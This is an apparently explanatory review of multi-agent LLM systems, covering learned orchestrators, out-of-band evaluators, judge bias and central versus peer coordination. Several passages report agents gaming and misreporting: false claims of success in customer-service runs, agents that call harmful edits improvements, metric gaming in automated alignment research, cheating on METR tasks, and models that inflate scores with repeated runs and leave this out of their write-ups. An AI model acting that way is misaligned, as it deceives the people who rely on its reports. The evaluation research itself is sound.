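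Training adjusts the puppeteer's parameters θ after a batch of N runs:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ over runs [R · Σ over steps ∇ log π(a(t) | S(t))]

The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the chosen agent more likely, and α scales the adjustment. A run with a high reward therefore makes all its choices more likely in similar situations.

The next table compares average scores from early and late in training across arithmetic, general knowledge, software development and writing sentences from unrelated concepts. AFlow, the competing method with the highest average score, searches for a good workflow for a single agent.

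| Agents' models | Early | Late | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several large models | 0.689 | 0.773 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.1 405B only | 0.667 | 0.745 | 0.690 |
| Several small models | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B only | 0.507 | 0.615 | 0.536 |

AFlow used only the Llama model of the matching size, so the second and fourth rows give the fairer comparison. Training helped in both. With several small models, training added almost nothing on average, and scores fell on arithmetic and software development. The team of small models already led AFlow early in training, so its lead probably came more from the choice of models and the basic design than from what the puppeteer learned.

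Token use fell during training in most settings. The puppeteer tended to end runs earlier when the agents were large models and to pick agents that used fewer tokens when they were small. Allowing longer chains or more parallel ones increased token use and sometimes lowered accuracy. The puppeteer started from a 70-billion-parameter model, five times the size of the largest of the small workers, so a saving in the workers' tokens may overstate the saving in total computation. Training used at most 200 examples, which Dang and colleagues suggest was too few for some tasks.

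The reward doesn't depend on how the team reached its answer. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a verified answer of the same cost, and a useful criticism gets no reward if the team still answers incorrectly. Every choice in a run also shares the credit or blame for the result, whether or not it helped. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains a newer orchestrator and tries to reduce this problem by assigning credit to individual milestones within a task. It also uses a separate reward for each objective so that one doesn't obscure another.

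*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the puppeteer's workers do not learn, so their existing skills limit what better direction can achieve.

Rewarding average performance can also be a mistake in research, where one excellent result is worth more than many decent ones. Si and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas, using experimental results as the reward. Its ideas improved on average, but the best ones did not, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. They did not train a controller, but one trained only on average scores could similarly come to favor safe directions.

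### An adviser and a reluctant visitor

*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) tests a controller on two agents whose aims conflict, unlike the puppeteer's workers, which share a goal. One agent plays a chatbot on a financial company's website and tries to persuade visitors to speak with a human adviser. The other plays a visitor with one of six personas and is meant to resist realistically. Both are language models, and no real customers took part.

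The controller, called the Experience Orchestrator, chooses whether the chatbot should offer a meeting, build trust with general guidance, show calculations, or suggest questions to ask an adviser. It uses a contextual bandit that considers information such as the pages the visitor has viewed. The bandit receives a reward of 1 if the visitor agrees to contact an adviser and has become less resistant, and 0 otherwise. If the visitor's resistance doesn't change for three turns, the system switches approach or ends the conversation.

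Another part of the system tracks that resistance, which the visitor agent reports after each turn. It uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that also keeps cars at a steady speed:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · Σe + Kd · (e(t) − e(t−1))

The error e(t) is the target resistance minus the reported resistance. The first term is proportional to the current error, the second to the sum of the errors so far, and the third to the latest change in the error. In the paper's example, the target is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the visitor has reported 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. With Kp = 1, Ki = 0.2 and Kd = 0.5, the three terms are −0.34, −0.29 and +0.005, so u is about −0.63. The size of u determines how far the visitor's next report may move.

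This mechanism undermines the experiment because the controller restricts part of its own measure of success. When resistance is falling, the software lets the visitor report the same or a lower score, but not a higher one, and the final score partly determines whether the conversation counts as a success. Visitors in the control condition had no such restriction.

The researchers ran 60,425 simulations with several versions of the bandit and eight "friction models", or rules for how visitors react to an unsuitable approach. On a broad measure, which counts any outcome that suits the persona as a success, all the bandit versions succeeded in roughly 77% to 80% of cases, compared with 59.5% for a chatbot with only a prompt. On a stricter measure, which requires contact with an adviser and a final resistance below 0.40, the best version scored 78.1% and the control 46.1%.

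Part of this 32-point gain may come from the restriction on the visitor's reports. The control is also poorly defined. The paper describes it as a model choosing its own approach, but elsewhere labels it "random" and attributes its failures to random choices.

The average hides large differences between personas:

| Simulated visitor | Prompt only | Experience Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Young and impatient | 0.6% | 69.3% |
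| Sceptical about fees | 1.0% | 63.8% |
| Bereaved | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| The other three | Over 90% each | 0.1 to 3.9 points higher |

Success fell by 24.5 points for bereaved visitors. Liss and colleagues suggest that the prompted chatbot naturally offered these visitors a human to talk to, while the controller imposed a sales strategy when sympathy would have been enough.

The paper's strongest claim is that the choice of policy explains 97% of the "between-factor" variance in outcomes and the friction model explains 3%. These are shares of the variation that the two factors explain together, not of all the variation. If together they explained a tenth of the total, policy would account for 9.7% of it.

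The control's success rate ranged from under 1% to over 90% depending on the persona, but persona was not one of the two factors in the analysis. The versions of the bandit also differed little on the broad measure. If the analysis counted the control as one of the policies, the 97% may largely reflect the difference between having the controller and not having it. Either way, the figure compares policy with one set of simulation rules, so it is weak evidence of how much policy matters compared with persona.

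The reward does not measure whether speaking with an adviser is good for the visitor. Some visitors may want only to read about pensions, and the paper distinguishes completing the visitor's own task from agreeing to contact. Yet the bandit receives no reward when a visitor finds what they need and leaves. When two agents have conflicting aims, a controller with this reward favors one agent's aims over the other's.

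### A small model that picks from a menu

*Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration via System One-Guided Computational Division of Labor* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents S1-MAS, a system whose controller needs much less compute. Choosing a direction often means picking from a short list, which doesn't require a model that can write. The controller, Laya, is therefore a small "System One" model, built to choose quickly among fixed options. A similarly small model, Qwen3-0.6B, finds relevant passages, and a larger model such as GPT-4o does the work.

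After a worker has answered, the system goes through these steps:

1. The controller picks a sentence from the original question to check against the current answer. For a question about a train journey, it might pick the sentence that gives the departure time.
2. The reader finds the parts of the worker's response that deal with that sentence.
3. Ordinary code lists the tasks that are possible at this point. A worker could solve the question afresh, split it into parts, reason backwards, review the answer, repair a defect or compare two conflicting answers.
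4. The controller scores each task and the option to finish, and picks the highest.

The team stops after at most four worker responses. Code then returns one of the existing answers, usually the most frequent, so no model has to write a final version. Workers can receive at most 2,048 tokens of earlier responses per question, so the amount they read does not keep growing as it does in a free conversation.

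On six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, S1-MAS averaged 94.0%. The best rival team, DyLAN, averaged 93.1%, and a single direct answer from GPT-4o averaged 89.0%. The lead over DyLAN is small compared with the variation between repeated runs, but S1-MAS used far fewer GPT-4o tokens. It used 847 per question, compared with 10,226 for DyLAN and 3,911 for the rival team that used the fewest. A direct answer used 188. These counts exclude the two small models. The measured times include them, and S1-MAS was still at least 58% faster on average than the other teams.

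Zhou and colleagues also replaced the controller while keeping the workers, possible tasks and budgets the same, which isolated the choice of direction better than most experiments do. The workers used GPT-4o-mini. The token figures are totals for three tests.

| Who chose the next step | Average accuracy | GPT-4o-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The small controller | 84.2% | 536,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1% | 2,190,000 |
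| Random choice | 82.3% | 542,000 |
| The small controller, without the reader | 82.4% | 482,000 |

Using a larger model as the controller did not improve the choices and took four times as many tokens. Choosing at random lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the system's accuracy must come from the workers, the list of sensible tasks and the rule for picking an answer. Short exam questions also limit how much a controller can help, since a bad choice wastes only one response out of four. The controller could matter far more in a research project, where it might prevent a wasted day of experiments.

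This controller had no training on the tasks, so it has no reward and gets no feedback on whether its choices led to right answers. The rules used in place of a reward also have gaps. The controller can finish as soon as there is an answer, even one that no worker has checked. The system records which checks workers have attempted, but not whether the answer passed them. When the system returns the most frequent answer, it relies on agreement between responses from the same model, which can all contain the same mistake.

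## What an evaluator can observe and how its judgment fails

Acceptance checks and controllers both depend on evidence about the work, and separating the evaluator from the workers doesn't by itself improve that evidence. A separate evaluator can still misjudge the work because it relies on the workers' account, shares their model's preferences, or bases its judgment on a single number.

For the slow web service, an evaluator could draw on four kinds of evidence:

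| Evidence | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The workers' account | A message blaming the new query | In-band |
| The work itself | The code of the release and of the proposed fix | In-band |
| A test that the evaluator runs | Load times on the test server | Out-of-band |
| Effects after the fix goes live | Load times for real customers | Out-of-band |

An evaluator can sometimes judge whether a task is done from in-band evidence alone. It can read a file to check that the worker wrote a function of under 20 lines, but it can't tell from any file whether customers' pages now load faster.

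### Three evaluators for one sign-up page

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, kept the agent and its task the same and changed only the evaluator. The agent edited a website's sign-up page to maximize sign-ups. After each edit, a program simulated a fixed group of visitors and counted how many signed up. The count depended on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps, and whether it had a clear sign-up button. The program reused the same random numbers within each run, so any change in the count came from the edit, not chance.

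The simulator ran on a network that the agent could not reach. To verify this, the researchers put a secret string on that network and confirmed before every run that the agent could not fetch it. The string never appeared in the agent's files or output.

They compared three evaluators:

- Self-approval: an edit stands if the agent reports that it is an improvement.
- In-band judge: a stronger model reads the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt demands evidence, tells it to reject by default, and warns that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups.
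- Out-of-band evaluator: an edit stands only if the simulated sign-ups rise. The agent then learns the verdict and the new count.

After a rejection, the harness restored the last accepted page. Each evaluator oversaw three runs of six edits, for 54 edits in total. The agent claimed that every edit was an improvement, but 56% brought no gain.

| Evaluator | Edits accepted, out of 18 | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
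|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| In-band judge | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Out-of-band | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The sign-up figures are averages of three runs, and the original page averaged 33.3. When the agent approved its own edits, the page ended with 19% fewer sign-ups than at its best. In one of those runs, the first three edits removed steps and rewrote the headline, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added material such as a customer's testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent reported all six edits as improvements.

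The judge's 44% is the share of harmful edits among those it accepted, rather than the rate at which it accepted harmful edits. The paper's other rates imply the underlying counts. Of the 18 edits the judge saw, 8 were improvements and 10 were useless or harmful. It accepted 5 of the improvements (63%) and 4 of the others (40%), so 4 of its 9 acceptances (44%) were mistakes. With so few edits, chance could explain the difference between the two acceptance rates.

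The judge's reasons were plausible. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites over possible broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. It also rejected the removal of the email verification step, on the grounds that this would only bring in unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted that edit as a gain of 7, but many businesses would also reject it. If that edit is counted as bad, the judge accepted 4 of 11 bad edits and 5 of 7 good ones.

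The judge could measure the page's size but could not determine how strongly size affected the simulated visitors. Testimonials could not help in the simulator, though real visitors might respond to them. The size of the judge's disadvantage therefore depends on how the researchers built the simulator. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail on real websites too. By some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts favour bring no improvement or make the results worse.

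### Where the gap closed

On a control task, the page had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. All the evaluators knew these requirements and could check them from the files. The in-band judge accepted every edit that met another requirement and rejected every edit that didn't. Under self-approval, half the accepted edits still achieved nothing, although on this task they were harmless changes such as polishing the wording.

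An earlier version of the experiment cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of the edits the judge accepted on the control task were useless. That figure fell to zero once the judge received the complete files, the changes and its past verdicts. An in-band evaluator can therefore fail because it wasn't given the information it needed, even when that information is in the files.

Park and Choi also tested whether the out-of-band evaluator helped mainly by telling the agent the sign-up count. In a variant, the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted the edit. The final page averaged 110.0 sign-ups in this variant (runs ranged from 104 to 122) and 113.0 when the agent also saw the count (92 to 130). The runs varied too much to detect a small difference, but most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad edits.

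This was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per condition. It supports out-of-band checks, but it tested a single agent in a loop, so it doesn't show how they would affect a team in conversation. The out-of-band evaluator was certain to score 0% because it accepted only edits that raised the count. The researchers also changed their main measure after drafting their plan. The original measure counted only edits with exactly zero effect, and all three evaluators would have scored 0% on it, because every bad edit that the two in-band evaluators accepted had lowered the count. The new definition makes more sense, and the paper discloses the change.

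### Confident reports of work that never happened

Agents often report success when they have failed, which can mislead any evaluator that reads their messages. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those (36%) the closing message claimed success. For example, an agent might announce a refund that isn't in the company's database. This share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning that an action must have worked, without checking.

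In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures came with a false report of success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% did. Independent checking may discourage false reports, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

Advani then asked five judge models to tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

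Advani blames confident wording for the judges' difficulty, but the evidence is mixed. The judges rated conversations that ended with a confident claim as more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure. A careful judge would do the same, because an admission is good evidence of failure. Hiding the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges' difficulty had other causes too.

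In a second test, with agents that used personal apps for payments, music and shopping, no judge scored above 0.54. This is weak evidence about the judges' accuracy, because all the runs in the comparison had failed. Some agents admitted failing and others didn't, but a perfect judge would have recognised every run as a failure and also scored about 0.5.

Judges can do much better with other evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phone apps. The best judge on each of six benchmarks was right in 88% to 99% of cases. These judges could look at screenshots, which show the phone's state and not just the agent's description of it. They still missed successes that left no visible trace, such as a setting changed internally. Choosing a judge by its results on the other five benchmarks lowered accuracy by up to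 4.5 points, so a designer should test a judge on the kind of work it will evaluate.

### Leniency and self-preference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that judge models favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers like their own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could recognise their own writing, and that those better at recognising it also favoured it more.

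Such biases are hard to measure because they are hard to separate from real differences in answer quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that models mostly gave each other's answers between 0.90 and 1.0 out of 1, which could reflect leniency or good answers from strong models. Similarly, a model may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these two explanations by comparing a judge's score for its own answer with a reference judgment of that answer's quality.

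Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if they scored within 0.25 points of each other, and counted how often a judge picked its own. They then subtracted a baseline calculated without the judge's own answers, to remove the effect of general preferences, such as for a certain style.

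More capable judges were not reliably fairer, and some of the most capable strongly favoured their own answers. However, the method assumes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can recognise when answers are equal in quality. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, and their groupings agreed with the method on about 80% of pairs.

Some models rate their own answers higher than other judges do, and others rate them lower. *UDA* (2025) found differences from −38% to +90% on one test, so designers can't correct for self-preference by deducting a fixed amount.

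Preference can also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tests models that read both images and text. It includes twelve pairings of a Qwen-based judge with another Qwen-based model, and in nine of them the judge favored the related model. Chance alone would produce about six, so this is only suggestive. Still, a designer who wants an independent evaluator should probably choose one from a different model family.

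### A forest hidden in an average

An evaluator can have accurate, independent measurements and still choose badly if it looks only at their average. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked an agent to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering its predictions everywhere would correct them in those regions but make them worse in places that do burn, such as boreal forest.

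In one run, the agent produced two serious candidates:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Demoted |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The candidates differed by only 0.0007 overall, which is within measurement noise, but by 0.082 on boreal forest. An average can hide a loss that large. If the overall score were the average of 50 regions, a fall of 0.082 in one region would lower it by 0.0016, while gains of 0.01 in twelve others would raise it by 0.0024, so the overall score would rise even though the model had become much worse in one region.

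The system requires an account of where each serious candidate helps and where it does harm. It then gives the candidate one of five roles:

- Score winner: it has the best overall score but fails the regional test.
- Defended candidate: it holds up both overall and by region.
- Tradeoff: it repairs one part of the model and damages another.
- Informative failure: it shows that a direction does not work.
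- Rejected shortcut: the evaluator refuses to count it.

A monitoring program outside the agent waits until the result files are complete, then sends a summary to a judge model. The judge suggests a role and recommends whether to intervene. The monitor decides what message to send, so the judge's advice is not binding by itself. The monitor can demote a candidate the agent would accept, or reopen a run the agent treats as finished. In one run, the monitor forced the agent to try more combinations, but the agent still kept the original model. In another, it stopped the agent from finishing with a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline.

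The clearest evidence comes from the single run with the two candidates above. The judge and the agent both used GPT-5.5, so the better decision did not come from using a different model. It may have come from the regional evidence, the explicit roles or the judge's separation from the agent. A fixed rule might have worked as well. Rajasekaran's evaluator set a minimum for every criterion, and a similar minimum for every region would have rejected the aggressive candidate without a judge.

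A metric can also stop being useful partway through a project. A-EVO Lab describes an automated system that trained a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks. In the weakest area of reasoning, the system's internal score reached record highs while performance on the outside test did not change. The system could detect this mismatch only because it had an outside result to compare with, and it then stopped trying to raise the internal score.

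An outside measurement can also miss rule violations, because an agent can break the rules and still get the right result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) excludes customer-service runs in which the agent reached the correct final state but broke rules along the way, for instance by skipping a required check. This lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. A judge model identified many of these violations by reading the transcripts, which contained evidence that the database did not. People who checked 150 of its verdicts agreed with 89% of them.

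### Gaming and overstated results

An agent under pressure to score well may also look for ways to pass the test without doing what the test's designers intended, whereas the earlier failures can occur without any such attempt. Anthropic reports that agents doing automated alignment research gamed their metric in ways its researchers had not anticipated. It concludes that the bottleneck in such research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good evaluations.

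When a model cheats on an evaluation, its result can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts the cheating. METR (2026) measures a task's length by the time it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR therefore doesn't rely on any of the three figures.

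Agents can also mislead by leaving things out of their reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method.

Both models struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky result could make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. After the researchers excluded the inflated gains and adjusted for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement,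 and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so an evaluator that only looked for false statements could have passed them. They conclude that people would need to check all such research carefully, which reduces the value of automating it. The problem persisted in newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it based its method on a partial version of the published one without saying so.

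The transcripts were useful here because they recorded what the write-ups omitted. Park and Choi cite a similar result from Gabor and colleagues, where a judge model was very good at detecting gaming on coding tasks and hidden tests added little. An evaluator that reads the full record can catch some misconduct that isn't visible in a final score, if the record shows it.

### What the remedies cost

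Using a different model as the evaluator can reduce the preferences it shares with the agent, and Lu and colleagues found the largest gains with a checker from another model family. But changing the model doesn't give the evaluator the evidence it lacks. Park and Choi's judge was stronger than the agent and still approved harmful edits.

Asking a judge to compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, takes less work because it only requires a new prompt. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, which leaves most of the bias in place.

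Using several models as judges costs far less than using people. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, about 4 cents per answer, and estimate that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The two models' scores were within one point of each other for 91% of the answers. This agreement is reassuring only if the judges don't make the same mistakes, and Iyengar's results with eight judges show that they often do.

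A simple trained classifier can also help find false reports of success. Advani trained classifiers on word patterns in customer-service conversations, and they scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. They take about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge takes about four seconds. But they need labelled examples from each kind of work. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, scores fell to about 0.7.

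The paper exaggerates the classifier's practical advantage over the judges. It reports that flagging a tenth of conversations would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the other published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test and 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught at most 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging a tenth of the conversations. Half the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, so a person would still have to review everything it flagged.

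Outside tests address the lack of evidence most directly, but somebody has to build and maintain them for each kind of work. Real measurements are also slower and noisier than simulated ones. If a page gets about 100 sign-ups a day, chance alone often moves the count by 10, and detecting an edit that adds 5 a day would take about a month of data on each version. A rule that accepts only measured gains also blocks useful maintenance, as well as changes that make things worse before improving them.

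Telling the worker less can make an outside test harder to exploit. Park and Choi warn that, over many rounds, an agent could use the counts it receives to work out how the simulator scores pages. Their verdict-only variant reveals much less and apparently performs almost as well.

Designers can also let the workers contest a verdict. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, describe a system called buddyMe that does this after each task:

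1. The evaluator runs or inspects the files that the worker produced, then scores the work on six criteria, such as truthfulness and efficiency.
2. A "defender" agent, which represents the worker, accepts the evaluation or replies with a factual objection of up to 200 characters.
3. The evaluator considers the objection and may change its scores.
4. The discussion ends when the defender accepts, when the score changes by no more than 0.05 between rounds, or after 20 rounds.

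About 70% of discussions ended because the defender accepted the verdict, 25% because the score had settled, and about 5% because they reached the round limit. After the first round, objections usually changed a score by no more than 0.05 out of 1. A discussion that runs to the limit can add as many as 40 model calls, but most end within two or three rounds.

Contesting a verdict could correct an evaluator that has overlooked a file or misread a requirement. But the paper doesn't compare the verdicts before and after discussion with an independent measure of quality, so it is unclear whether they became more accurate. Small changes in a verdict could mean that the first one was fair, or that the evaluator was reluctant to revise it. The defender's role also gives it an incentive to argue for higher scores, which may get more bad work accepted along with the good.

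buddyMe reports a clearer benefit from keeping the evaluator's conversation history separate from the worker's. Scores averaged 0.12 higher when the two shared a history. That is more than twice the usual adjustment after an objection, so a defender would be a weak substitute for a separate history.

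## Tests of central against peer coordination on agent tasks

Most of the evaluators described so far worked with a single agent or with a team answering exam questions. A few larger experiments give teams longer tasks and vary how the members coordinate. A central agent often plans the work as well as judging it, so how far each result applies to evaluators depends on what that agent did.

### Five architectures on six benchmarks

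Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent, decentralized, centralized and hybrid. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They first posted the study in December 2025, and the current version has 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of agent teams, notes that the first two versions had 180.

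In the centralized teams, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds. In the decentralized teams, three agents debated as peers for three rounds. The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | One agent | Central | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
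| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% (−19.2%) | 32.2% (−6.5%) |

The peer figure for command-line tasks is an average of the paper's results for individual models.

Central teams beat peer teams on only two of the six benchmarks, by 2.2 points on finance and 1.2 on software issues. With all six weighted equally, peer teams averaged 46.1%, single agents 45.5% and central teams 43.9%. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so one task changes a model's score by five points. Across the 18 combinations of model and software benchmark, peer teams did better in eight, central teams in four, and six were ties.

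Most of the large gain on finance came from having several agents work on the question rather than from either form of coordination. Independent agents, which never communicate, also beat the single agent there, by 57%. This benchmark scores answers against experts' rubrics, so pasting three answers together might also raise the score by covering more of a rubric's points.

### Turns and budgets

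Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for every architecture. The budgets look less closely matched in steps. A single agent could take at most 10, three peers could take 27 between them, and three workers under an orchestrator could take 45.

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a central team 27.7 and a peer team 26.1. The reported overheads, 285% for central teams and 263% for peer teams, are the extra turns relative to a single agent. Both kinds of team exchanged about 11 messages per task. Single agents and central teams had almost the same success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so central teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total.

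The two kinds of team therefore take about the same number of steps, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with a single agent. The single agent took fewer steps, which makes its results more impressive, and the teams' gain on finance may be partly due to their extra steps.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and planning to the structure of the tasks. In a merger analysis, one agent can read the news and regulation, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. They can work at the same time, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent has to do this work in sequence and may run out of steps before it has gone far enough into any part of it.

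Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, needs only one agent, which looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In the paper's example, a central team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. But looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

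An evaluator could have rejected this division of work as pointless, but the orchestrator that proposed it also checked progress. The failure was mainly in planning, so it provides little evidence about whether a central check would have helped a team that divided the work sensibly or did not divide it at all.

The best coordination structure can vary even within one kind of work. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (2026), a benchmark for coordinating a simulated factory, covers four structures, three models and two software frameworks. Changing the structure affected the results more than changing the model or the framework did.

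### What error amplification measures

The best-known figures from Kim and colleagues concern error amplification. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, peers who discussed the task 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and central teams 4.4 times. Central coordination therefore reduced amplification by a factor of 3.9 compared with independent work, but by only 1.8 compared with discussion. The comparison with discussion is the better test of a central evaluator, because agents in independent teams don't see each other's work and so can't notice each other's mistakes.

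The rates of particular kinds of error show how much of the improvement came from communication of any sort:

| Kind of error | Independent | Peers | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory claims | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitted context | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failed coordination | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Peers who talked to each other avoided most of the contradictions and omissions that central teams avoided, and did equally well on numerical errors.

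These amplification factors also don't measure how often a team fails. Kim and colleagues estimate them from the tokens in the traces, as the extra work that coordination failures cause. A second measure, at the level of whole tasks, is simpler:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

The paper reports that a team's failure rate is roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's, but the ratio varies widely between tasks. For central teams, the success rates above give 36.9/65.1 = 0.57 on finance and 71.8/43.2 = 1.66 on planning. Average failure rates across all six benchmarks give 1.03 for central teams and 0.99 for peer teams. A central team can therefore have lower trace-level amplification than a peer team and still complete fewer tasks.

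It is also unclear whether the orchestrator's checking caused the lower figure. Banu's detection-rate formula could explain it, but so could a better division of work. No condition had an orchestrator that only planned or only checked.

### How far the results predict others

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations, using the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in configurations left out of the fitting. A version with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents already reaches 0.360.

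Error amplification was not a significant predictor by itself (p = 0.66), but it seemed to do more harm where a single agent already performed well (p = 0.022). However, the regression uses the same amplification value for an architecture on every benchmark, and with only five architectures, it cannot separate the effect of amplification from that of their other differences.

The regression is better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on three newer models in the web-browsing test, where it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three. Central teams did best with Gemini 3 Flash, peer teams did best with Gemini 3 Pro, and the two tied with GPT-5.2.

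### When a capable model gains less

The paper's main practical rule is that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of software issues alone and 35% in either kind of team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% alone to 55% in a centrally coordinated team and 45% in a peer team. But each result comes from 20 tasks, so scores this extreme would tend to move towards the middle even if coordination had no effect.

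The statistics support this saturation effect less clearly than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. The regression term that holds up best shows that tasks easier for a single agent are also easier for the other architectures. The saturation term measures whether extra agents help less on such tasks, and its p-value rises to 0.105 after allowing for the small number of benchmarks and to 0.084 after correcting for the number of terms tested.

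Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of why ability might matter. Suppose that a fraction p of agents have the right answer. In one round of discussion, each wrong agent becomes right with probability u and each right agent becomes wrong with probability v. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)u − pv

The change is positive only when p is below u/(u + v). If u is 0.3 and v is 0.1, the break-even point is 75%. A team at 60% rises to 66%, while one at 90% falls to 84%.

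An evaluator can raise the break-even point by blocking harmful changes. If it lets through 90% of the helpful changes and 20% of the harmful ones, u becomes 0.27, v becomes 0.02 and the break-even point rises to 93%. Evaluation would then matter most for capable teams, which have more right answers to lose. The model keeps u and v fixed however many peers are right, which the experiments on conformity make doubtful.

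Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in central teams on the web-browsing test. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by two to five points. The differences are small, so this is only weak evidence that a team's success depends more on the quality of its workers than on the orchestrator's judgment.

### Agents that choose their own roles

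Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested eight coordination protocols in over 20,000 runs with up to 256 agents. The paper reports detailed results for four of them:

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. They then work in parallel.
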